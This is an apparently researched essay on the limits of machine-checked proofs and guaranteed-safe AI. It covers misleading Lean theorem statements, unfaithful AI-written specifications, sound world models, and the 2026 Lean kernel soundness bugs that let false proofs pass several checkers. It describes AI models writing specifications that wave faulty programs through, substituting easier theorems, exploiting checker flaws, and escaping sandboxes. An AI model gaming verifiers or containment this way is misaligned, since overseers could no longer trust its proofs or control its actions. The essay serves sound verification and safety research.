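Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, set out to get a misleading theorem past Lean's proof checkers. The theorem was supposed to state a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. It required p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. These are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it gives zero wherever the answer would be negative, so 6 − 20 = 0. The condition therefore only requires p + q to be at most n, which the primes 3 and 3 always satisfy.

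All six checkers correctly accepted the theorem, which is true as written. Karazoupis then used ordinary arithmetic to test the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the wrong sum for all of them except 6. More checkers would not have helped, because they would all have checked the same statement. The one-line trick was deliberate, so the experiment shows that such theorems are possible but does not show that they are common. Karazoupis worries that a similar line could appear among millions of lines of AI-written proof that nobody can read in full.

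Karazoupis used Comparator, a tool that checks whether a submitted proof proves the requested theorem. The user supplies a file with the theorem and a list of permitted axioms, according to the tool's page on Reservoir, the package index for Lean. This stops an AI from substituting an easier theorem, but only if whoever wrote the file stated the theorem correctly.

Buzzard wrote his post after OpenAI's October release of AI-written papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. He lists questions to ask before accepting that a theorem is right because Lean checked it. The first is whether the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, he found around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the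 paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the papers will fail his tests, but he objects that nobody has yet done the tests for many of them.

His second question is whether the code compiles, and checking this can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

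A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, but some statements depend on many definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's main library, Mathlib, which human experts check carefully. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

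This is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false. If a definition were slightly wrong, a real group would probably be missing from the list, and no proof would exist. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because the more groups the list includes, the easier it is to prove that every group is on it. The same reasoning gives almost no support for the plant's specification, because a controller might provably keep the pressure under 10 bar even if 10 bar is the wrong limit.

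### When the proof differs from the written argument

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, make a different complaint, which concerns arguments rather than theorem statements. In September 2026 OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two proofs use different arguments. For instance, one lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5. In a later estimate of the pressure, both the bound and the reasoning behind it differ.

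They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but argue that this doesn't show that the written proof is correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. In a smaller example, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to put this argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors, which compiled. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for evaluating mathematical proofs, therefore treats a formal result as strong evidence about a step only if it addresses the same step and faithfully expresses the original claim.

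For the plant, a difference between the engineers' written reasoning and the formal proof would matter only if somebody relied on the written reasoning. Suppose the engineers' report argues that the pressure stays under 10 bar because it never rises faster than 0.2 bar a second, and the formal proof doesn't use that claim. The 10-bar guarantee still holds, but a colleague who later uses the 0.2 figure to justify a slower valve is relying on something no verifier has checked.

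Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If so, no program could translate every text faithfully. This result covers only the worst case and doesn't measure how often a good translator makes mistakes on ordinary text.

### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

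Agarwal and colleagues tested whether specifications written by AI models matched what was meant, using 581 problems from programming contests. Each model read a problem in English and wrote a specification for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The researchers then checked whether the specification accepted valid inputs and right answers and rejected invalid inputs and wrong answers. Many of the hardest tests came from contestants who had devised inputs to break one another's programs.

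The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, while three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. (Newer models would presumably do better.) GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored about 77% if the tests had covered only valid inputs and right answers, so a large share of its errors were specifications that accepted invalid inputs or wrong answers. It could often solve the problems it had specified wrongly, and wrote a correct program for 153 of 187 such problems.

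Misu and colleagues started from existing Java programs. The verifier accepted 14,936 specifications, nearly all written by AI. Of these, 22.7% placed no condition on the result, and only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Several of the AI models were already old. The automatic scoring is also rough, as it matched the judgement of two experienced programmers on only 67 of the 100 specifications they rated for adequacy.

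The plant's engineers would be more interested in what happens when the program has a bug. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models an English requirement together with a C program that a contestant had written and that gave wrong answers. They didn't tell the models that the program was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail. There were 903 such programs:

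| Model | Faithful specification | Bug passed: specification followed the faulty program | Bug passed: specification too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 | 36 | 33 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other attempts would have done no harm, because they contained syntax errors or otherwise failed verification, and an engineer would have looked again. The dangerous specifications let a faulty program pass verification, which happened for about 4% of the programs with GPT-5.5 and 9% with GPT-5.4-mini. In more than half of these cases, the model had written the bug into the specification as if it were intended. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and they could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may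 have been faithful.

### What the available checks can find

The most direct check is for a person to read the specification, and some tools make this easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper, so that an author can compare them without reading the proof. *KAPPA* (2026), which checks proofs in statistics papers, has reviewers compare the Lean statements with the paper's and uses a separate label for those that differ in meaning.

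Readers sometimes misjudge specifications. In Silva and colleagues' data, people had labelled 218 specifications by hand as strong or weak. The tool's evidence contradicted 20 of these labels, and in 19 of those cases people had labelled a weak specification strong. AI reviewers are not obviously better. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were wrong.

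DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, doubt that there will be enough readers. They have argued since 1979 that people come to trust a theorem by reading, criticizing and using it. They count specification among three fatal faults of automated proof. The volume of formal proof is growing. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, whereas Anthropic's system produced its 13 million lines on Fermat in 11 days. But to check the specification, people need to read only the statement and its definitions. For the finite simple groups, these take up 5,600 of more than 250,000 lines.

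Another check is mutation, deliberately damaging the program to see whether verification then fails. If it still succeeds, the specification may be too weak. Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, tried this on 794 real-world programs. They examined some of the changes that verification had missed and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. Misu and colleagues report that for the letter-swapping program, verification failed for 36% of the damaged versions with the poor specification, 9% with an empty one and 94% with an exact one. A high failure rate shows that the specification fits the program closely, so the rate can be very high even when a model has copied a bug from the program into the specification.

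A counterexample is easier for people to judge than a score, and judging it doesn't require knowing formal logic. Silva and colleagues tested a specification for a program that works out how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification required only that the answer not be negative. Their tool found a second program that always answers 0 and still passes verification, and an input for which the original program answers 462. The tool automatically found such a program and input for 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications in their collection.

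Engineers can also write wrong answers themselves and check that the specification rejects them. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used such tests on 110 programs and had the model try again whenever its specification accepted a wrong answer. A comparison with experts' solutions still revealed four specifications that required too much of the output or too little of the input.

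The remaining option is to have several people or models write the specification independently. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had two AI models separately turn the eligibility rules of 96 clinical trials into formal conditions. When both were copies of the same model, they agreed on 59.3% of the documents that could be compared. The pair with the newest models agreed on 34.4% and contradicted each other on 42.7%. Some disagreement was likely because Maji told one model to follow the wording exactly and the other to work out what the doctors intended. In an earlier version, both models received the same list of facts taken from the text, and 50 of 52 documents passed on the first attempt. That agreement is weak evidence that a specification is correct, because the shared list left the models hardly anything to disagree about. A contradiction between independent versions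 is useful even when nobody knows which is right, because it shows which sentence to reread.

These figures allow a rough guess at whether the doubt about the plant's specification is closer to 1% or to 10%. If an AI writes the specification and has a 78% chance of getting it right, like the best model on the contest problems, a reviewer who catches three-quarters of wrong specifications and never rejects a good one would leave a doubt of about 7%. A second, equally good and independent reviewer would reduce it to just under 2%. Two reviewers will often miss the same errors, so the real figure is probably between 2% and 7%. Getting below one in a thousand would take five such reviewers, all independent. Checks like these can therefore support a medium grade, with a few per cent of doubt, but not the assurance that a one-in-a-million guarantee seems to offer.

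Even that may be optimistic for the plant, because contest problems come with a complete written statement and official answers. Most of the checks compare the formal text with a written requirement or an existing program, and those checks would not reveal that the requirement covers pressure but not where the gas goes. A second team might notice the omission if it started by asking who could get hurt instead of working from the same document.

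## Whether the world model fits the world

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed-safe system requires a faithful world model. The model should include every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, should allow for too many possible outcomes rather than too few. A model can meet this requirement without making precise predictions. If the engineers assume that the pressure in the vessel rises by at most 0.2 bar a second, their model is faithful on this point as long as the pressure never rises faster. A model that assumes a rise of exactly 0.131 bar a second is more precise, but it is wrong whenever the rate is 0.14.

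A model is *sound* if it leaves out nothing that can happen, and *exact* if it also includes nothing that can't. A safety proof needs only a sound model. Write B for a set of possible behaviours:

$$B_{\text{real}} \subseteq B_{\text{model}} \subseteq B_{\text{safe}} \;\Rightarrow\; B_{\text{real}} \subseteq B_{\text{safe}}$$

The verifier checks that every behaviour in the model is safe. Fidelity is the separate requirement that the model include every real behaviour, and no proof about the model can establish it.

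### Over-approximating the vessel

Engineers usually get a sound model by over-approximation, which means replacing each uncertain quantity with a range wide enough to contain its true value. Suppose the controller opens the valve whenever the gauge reads 8 bar or more. The engineers measure the equipment and choose generous limits, which are invented for this example: the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a second, the gauge is off by at most 0.3 bar, and the valve takes at most 4 seconds to stop the rise.

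The proof then covers the worst case within the limits. The gauge can read just under 8 bar when the true pressure is just under 8.3, so the controller does nothing. By the next reading, a second later, the pressure may be 8.5 bar. The gauge now reads at least 8.2, so the controller opens the valve. The pressure can keep rising for up to 4 more seconds, by up to 0.8 bar, so it peaks at no more than 9.3 bar and stays under 10.

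On a given day, the pressure might rise by 0.13 bar a second, the gauge might read 0.1 bar too low and the valve might take 1.5 seconds. These figures all lie within the model's limits, so the proof covers that day even though the model doesn't predict any of them.

The model also has to include what happens between readings. Ciliberto and colleagues, whose gate lets an AI agent act only with a proof, require each model to include every state that an operation can pass through, as well as the state in which it ends.

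### What over-approximation costs

Wider limits make a model easier to trust, but they also make a proof harder to find. If the engineers allow for a valve that takes 8 seconds to open, the worst case becomes 10.1 bar and the proof fails, even if the real valve is never that slow. They could open the valve at 7 bar, which lowers the worst case to 9.1 bar but reduces production.

If the designers' model allows for a valve that never opens, no controller can keep the modelled pressure under 10 bar. The designers could then add a second valve, or estimate how often the valve sticks and accept a probabilistic guarantee, such as a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 10 bar. But that estimate becomes part of the model, so the guarantee also depends on the estimate being right.

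Over-approximation gets much harder when the system deals with people. The plant's staff may have only four buttons to press, so the engineers can allow for every sequence of presses. A chatbot's developers would have to allow for anything a person might do after reading a message. If their model includes a person who turns violent after any message, the verifier can't approve any message. To rule such people out, the developers would need a theory of psychology that nobody has.

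A model can also allow too few behaviours. At the extreme, the equations for the vessel contradict one another, so no behaviour satisfies them. Any safety claim about the model's behaviours is then trivially true, and a verifier would accept a proof that the pressure stays under 10 bar, or even under 1. Ciliberto and colleagues guard against this by requiring the agent to prove that the model allows at least one outcome for the action it requests. This check catches a model that allows no behaviours, but it would miss one that only leaves out the sticking valve.

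### Errors over a long run

The length of a run matters as well. At one step a second, the bound (1 − δ)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, with δ as the chance of a modelling error at each step, gives these lower limits on the probability that a policy proved safe in the model stays safe in reality:

| Length of run | Steps | δ of one in a million | δ of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 600 | 0.9994 | 0.9999994 |
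| 24 hours | 86,400 | 0.917 | 0.9999 |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 0.075 | 0.997 |
| 1 year | 31,536,000 | 2 in 100 trillion | 0.969 |

With δ at one in a million, the guarantee gives a bound of 0.9994 for a ten-minute run, but the bound for a year is too close to zero to be useful. Splitting the year into ten-minute runs helps only if a person or a monitoring program checks between runs that the model still fits. Without those checks, the 52,560 separate bounds multiply to the same tiny number.

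Showing that δ is small takes a long time. If the engineers watched the vessel for 35 days, or about three million steps, and the model was never wrong, they could be 95% confident that δ is below one in a million. That would support a bound of 0.99 for a run of less than three hours. To show with the same confidence that δ is below one in a billion, they would have to watch for 95 years.

These figures assume that each step is an independent trial and that conditions stay the same. Conditions might change, for example, if people drove more aggressively around self-driving cars once they got used to them, and an earlier safety record would then no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues, who give this example, expect powerful AI itself to create new situations of this kind.

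A constant δ suits errors that occur at random, such as a power surge, but not something the designers forgot. The radar station at Thule had a wrong model from the day it opened because the model left out the moon, which rises on a predictable schedule. The main uncertainty about such an omission is whether it exists. Thirty-five days without an incident are weak evidence against a sticking valve if the valve never had to open during that time.

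### A proof stops at the model

As Smith objected, a proof of correctness relates a program to a model, not the model to the world. He wrote in 1985 that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world, and that it wasn't clear what such a theory would look like.

Smith's everyday examples come from traffic lights. The designers assume that vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, but bicycles often don't. They also assume that vehicles cross the junction within a certain time, but Smith once saw a tractor only halfway across when the lights turned green for the other road. In the terms used here, the model of crossing times was unsound because it left out slow tractors.

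Smith also pointed out that simulations have the same limitation as proofs. A simulator is built from the model, so running a program in it only tests the program against the model. The plant's engineers could run their controller a billion times on a simulated vessel without learning that the real valve sticks, because they have to test the real valve to find that out.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but not about a program running on a machine, because that causes physical events. He concluded that, even in theory, no method of guaranteeing how programs perform can be completely reliable. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, objects that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem, yet it relates to dramatic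 effects in the real world. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

Paulson seems right. Physicists trust E = mc² because experiments support the assumptions behind it, and the engineers can test the assumptions behind their proof in the same way. But Fetzer's argument shows that the guarantee will always be conditional.

In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems don't exist. That is a good reason to give up on exact models. Sound models are still possible, because the engineers can bound how fast the pressure can rise without knowing how the gas swirls around the vessel.

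### Keeping the contract and keeping people safe

Ciliberto and colleagues turn Smith's distinction into two theorems. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a trip, and the contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, including fees. The first theorem, on compliance, guarantees that the recorded spending never exceeds 2,000 euros, whatever the agent tries. It rests on four of the paper's seven assumptions: sound checking, coverage, execution integrity and the one about the gate's control routine.

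The family cares about the money that actually leaves their account. The theorem about safety in the world therefore also needs fidelity, so that the records stay true, and adequacy. If w is the state of the world, s is the state of the records, and ρ(w, s) means that s truly describes w, adequacy requires:

$$\rho(w,s) \wedge C(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathit{Safe}(w)$$

Here C(s) means that the records comply with the contract. The link is easiest to establish if the records list each booking at its maximum possible cost. Real spending then can't exceed recorded spending, so a recorded total under 2,000 euros means that real spending is under 2,000 euros too.

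What a record means also affects how easy it is to keep true. "The hotel has a room for us" becomes false if the hotel cancels, but "The hotel confirmed the booking at three o'clock" stays true whatever happens later. Recording the weaker claim improves fidelity, but it may make the contract less adequate, since the family wants a room, not just a record of the confirmation.

Ciliberto and colleagues also show how engineers can avoid a model that is too wide to use. If the agent could act without going through the gate, the models would have to include everything any agent might do during every operation. That could include breaking the contract, and then no action would ever pass. The researchers therefore isolate the agent in a sandbox, so that the models can leave out its direct actions. This changes the world to fit the model, as the plant's engineers would do if they locked the control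 room instead of modelling everybody who might walk in.

The barrier then has to work as the engineers think it does. In Kang and Kim's example, OpenAI's sandbox had passed its tests but still had a way out.

### Bugs around verified code

The best evidence on how often such assumptions fail comes from software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code and ran the systems on networks and disks that misbehaved in ways the operating system permits. They found 16 bugs:

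| Source of the bug | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about messages | 5 | Verdi expected to receive each client's request in one piece |
| Assumptions about disks | 3 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Assumptions about memory and message size | 3 | Verdi crashed when a server that had been offline had too much to catch up on |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed one request to take effect twice |
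| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Eleven of the 16 came from wrong assumptions about the layers around the verified code. These layers are software, but for a verified server the network and the disk are the world. (Running out of memory is closer to a platform failure.)

Chapar's proof was valid, but the system could still produce a wrong result. Its algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues duplicated one message, which made a server apply an old update again. A user could then see the reply to a request but not the request itself, which the system was supposed to prevent. The developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties they had stated, but this network didn't have them.

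Only some of the eleven bugs contradicted a theorem. Nine made servers crash or hang, and neither Verdi nor Chapar tried to prove that servers keep running. But five bugs, spread across both systems, gave clients wrong results. So in two of the three systems, the proof rested on false assumptions about the system's surroundings. That share is far higher than the 5% doubt in the plant's invented figures, although three research prototypes are a tiny sample.

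The same study also supports verifying software. Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the verified systems carried out their protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with one another, and found none. In four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 such mistakes among 555 bugs reported in a year. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs from assumptions about the surrounding layers.

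The bugs were also concentrated in the code connecting the verified parts to everything else. This code was typically only a few hundred lines long, so engineers who know where the proof stops can focus their tests there. A testing toolkit the researchers built could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Which assumptions engineers write down

Nobody can test an assumption that hasn't been stated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as cars, drones or industrial valves. It extracts 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from them. It counts a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out to be false, so "the environment behaves reasonably" doesn't qualify.

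They then gave each assumption one or more subject labels. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model, such as its form or its range of validity. Only 8.5% concerned sensors or perception, meaning the software that interprets sensor data. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet the papers seldom stated how good the sensors had to be for it to hold. Assumptions about neural networks were even rarer, though many of these systems use such networks.

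One paper in the survey does state its assumption about sensors precisely. Its guarantee holds if at most a set number of measurements go missing in any stretch of a given length. The plant's engineers could assume that at most two of any ten consecutive gauge readings are missing, and then test whether the gauge meets that limit. They would also have to redo the proof, because the worst case of 9.3 bar relied on a reading every second.

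Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting conditions. Likewise, the valve proof holds only if the run starts below 8.3 bar. If the plant restarts at 9.5 bar after a power cut, the guarantee doesn't apply, and an operator who has seen only the certificate might not know that.

The survey's researchers assigned the labels by hand, and they may have labeled some assumptions about sensors as assumptions about a model's form. They also caution that papers may omit assumptions to save space, so the engineers who build real systems may be more careful than the papers suggest. But anyone who relies on a published guarantee can check only the published assumptions.

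### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, criticized the guaranteed-safe approach in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one method among several. But he thinks that if you prove an AI safe relative to a world model, "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit," because you still have to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

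Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove formally that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, concede part of this. Even a perfect model of physics, they note, wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

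Dalrymple and colleagues, including Ammann, had already considered the worry that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. Threat modelling relies on such beliefs too, since it works only if the list of threats is complete. The engineers also need a complete list to build a sound world model, so if nobody thinks of the sticking valve, it will be missing from both the list and the model.

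This reply shows that other methods also need assumptions about the world, but not that those assumptions are equally hard to meet. Somebody who tests the real valve needs only some reason to expect that it will keep behaving as it did in the test, not a complete description of it. Engineers also have to make their assumptions explicit, and the survey by Li and colleagues suggests that they often don't, even in papers that contain proofs.

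Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to pose a serious danger, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI trying to escape needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a sound model has to include every plan that might. The AI's own understanding of the world might also be in a form that no person can check.

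Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof moves the problem, but moving it can make it easier. Without a proof, the plant's engineers would have to show that the controller responds safely to every sequence of readings. With one, they have to show that the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a second, that the gauge is off by at most 0.3 bar, and that the valve takes at most 4 seconds. They can check each limit with instruments and reuse the results when they replace the controller. For the DNA machine, nobody knows what the corresponding limits would be, and a model that allowed for every effect a sequence might have on a human body would rule out almost all DNA.

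## Whether the verifier accepts only valid proofs

A verifier is sound if every statement it accepts is true of the model. It may still reject true statements, and a verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Getting from an accepted certificate to a true statement about the plant's model takes two steps. Write T for the logical theory, π for a proof and φ for a statement:

$$\text{the checker accepts } \pi \text{ for } \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; T \text{ proves } \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi \text{ is true}$$

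A programming mistake in the checker can break the first step, and a flaw in the theory can break the second. Either may allow a proof of "False", the statement that is never true, and every other statement can then be proved too.

Lean is based on a type theory. Werner and Carneiro showed that this theory is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory is consistent with the addition of infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's theory and this extended set theory also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The claim that a program never violates its specification can be put in this form, so Lean's theory could prove a false claim of this kind only if that set theory did too.

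In October 2026, Hales relied on an older result of this kind in discussing whether Lean is reliable. Werner had shown in 1997 how to translate set theory, with some inaccessible cardinals added, into a close relative of Lean's theory and back again. Hales thinks this gives mathematicians some reassurance. It does so for the theory, but the flaws people found in Lean's kernel in 2026 were in the program, and no theorem about type theory can show that a programmer included every necessary check.

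### Why people trust a small kernel

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, much as 7 is a value of the type "whole number" in a programming language. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A program called the kernel checks that every part of the term has the right type.

The software that finds the proof can be huge and full of bugs. If it makes a mistake, it produces a term with the wrong type, and the kernel rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write kernels, therefore tells readers they can ignore bugs in the search and rely on the relatively small kernel. Lean can also export a proof to a file for other people's kernels to check. Chris Bailey wrote one such kernel, nanoda, in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself.

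An older design, which Robin Milner devised about half a century ago, doesn't need to store proofs. Only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem", and the rest of the program has to call the kernel to apply a rule of inference. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle work this way.

For a long time the verifier looked like the strongest of the four assumptions. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean over many years. All users of a proof assistant depend on the same kernel, so it gets far more scrutiny than one plant's specification. Proofs written without a checker are also prone to ordinary mistakes. Buzzard's post on Xena mentions that a sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers, all from the group that came without Lean code.

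### The bugs of 2026

Then AI models became good at finding bugs in kernels. In March 2026, people used an AI model to find seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. At that point, they had found none in Lean's official kernel.

Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July 2026, fixed a kernel flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the flaw to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), such a program could already defeat the check in cruder ways.

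Version 4.32.2 followed six days later, after somebody published a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture. The flaw it addressed was more serious, because a false proof could exploit it even if the user followed the recommended procedure and ran Comparator, according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. Version 4.34.0 blocked them on 14 September, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes each one.

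| Fixed | Kind of flaw | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A program in the same process could trick the kernel | Comparator was unaffected |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a type check in one kind of definition | nanoda had no such flaw, but lean4lean did |
| 14 September | The answer to an equality test could depend on earlier tests | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 14 September | A test answered "no" when it should have rejected the input | nanoda accepted the false proof, and lean4lean probably would not have |
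| 14 September | A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

In total, five flaws that each made it possible to prove any statement were fixed within eight weeks. In early July the claim "Lean's kernel accepts only valid proofs" was false, and anyone who had given it a probability of 0.999 was badly wrong.

A person can also misread what the kernel has done. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean's blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts up text, not a fault in the kernel's rules. The company had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

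### How a false proof passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false.

Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains how this happened. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

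The official kernel's bug concerned nested inductive types, which are types defined using a container of themselves, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition in a simpler form before checking it. Some parts of the definition could disappear in the rewriting, so the kernel never checked them.

nanoda did check those parts. But the old version had an unrelated bug, which was that it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. In the place where the official kernel never looked, Kumar's proof had an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a corrected version had come out about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models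 strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

Running lean4lean as a third checker would not have caught the bug, because Carneiro had copied the relevant part of its design, including the bug, from the official kernel. He is writing a proof that lean4lean is correct, but it didn't yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects Carneiro would have found the bug when he got to them.

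De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. This is right, but it is easy to overestimate the protection this gives. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent. If the invalid proofs arise by accident, only about one in a million gets past both.

An AI searching for an invalid proof that two checkers will both accept needs to find only one, so it hardly matters how rarely each checker makes a mistake on random proofs. The AI succeeds if it can find a bug in each checker and write a single proof that exploits both. If each checker has a 50% chance of containing a bug the AI can find, independently of the other, there is a 25% chance that both do. With five checkers, the chance that all of them do is about 3%. The 50% is invented, but it doesn't look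 pessimistic after the summer of 2026. The protection is somewhat better than this if the bugs are hard to combine. In the July case they were easy to combine, because the official kernel ignored whatever was in the unchecked place.

Counting checkers also overstates the protection when their authors have copied from one another or made the same mistake. nanoda doesn't share code with the official kernel, but it accepted one of the false proofs that led to the September fixes. According to Breitner, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers, has 36 entries, but 36 checkers with the same design may give much less protection than three with different designs.

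### Whether the kernel does too much

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, drew a harsher lesson from the Collatz case. He wrote that he knew of no instance where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs for a second checker takes a lot of memory, and he thinks it has very little benefit.

Two days later de Moura reported that Selsam, using an AI specialized in cybersecurity, had found more programming mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. It also caught both exploits of the equality-test flaw in September. These cases show that a second checker catches some attacks, but people were looking for bugs in all of them, so Paulson may still be right that no second checker has exposed a false proof that someone sincerely believed.

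Paulson's other objection seems stronger. Kernels like Lean's have complicated rules for inductive types built into them. In set theory or in the simpler type theory of HOL Light, people construct inductive types from a few axioms. The construction is laborious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can't lead to a contradiction. For anybody who cares mainly about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that comes with a proof of its own correctness. He admits that Isabelle, which he helped develop, has had more bugs than HOL Light or HOL4.

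Lean has since moved some way in this direction. In August Breitner released a tool that constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the expected rules hold. The tool does much the same work that Paulson describes, but after the fact. It also caught both exploits of the equality-test flaw.

### Honest and malicious proofs

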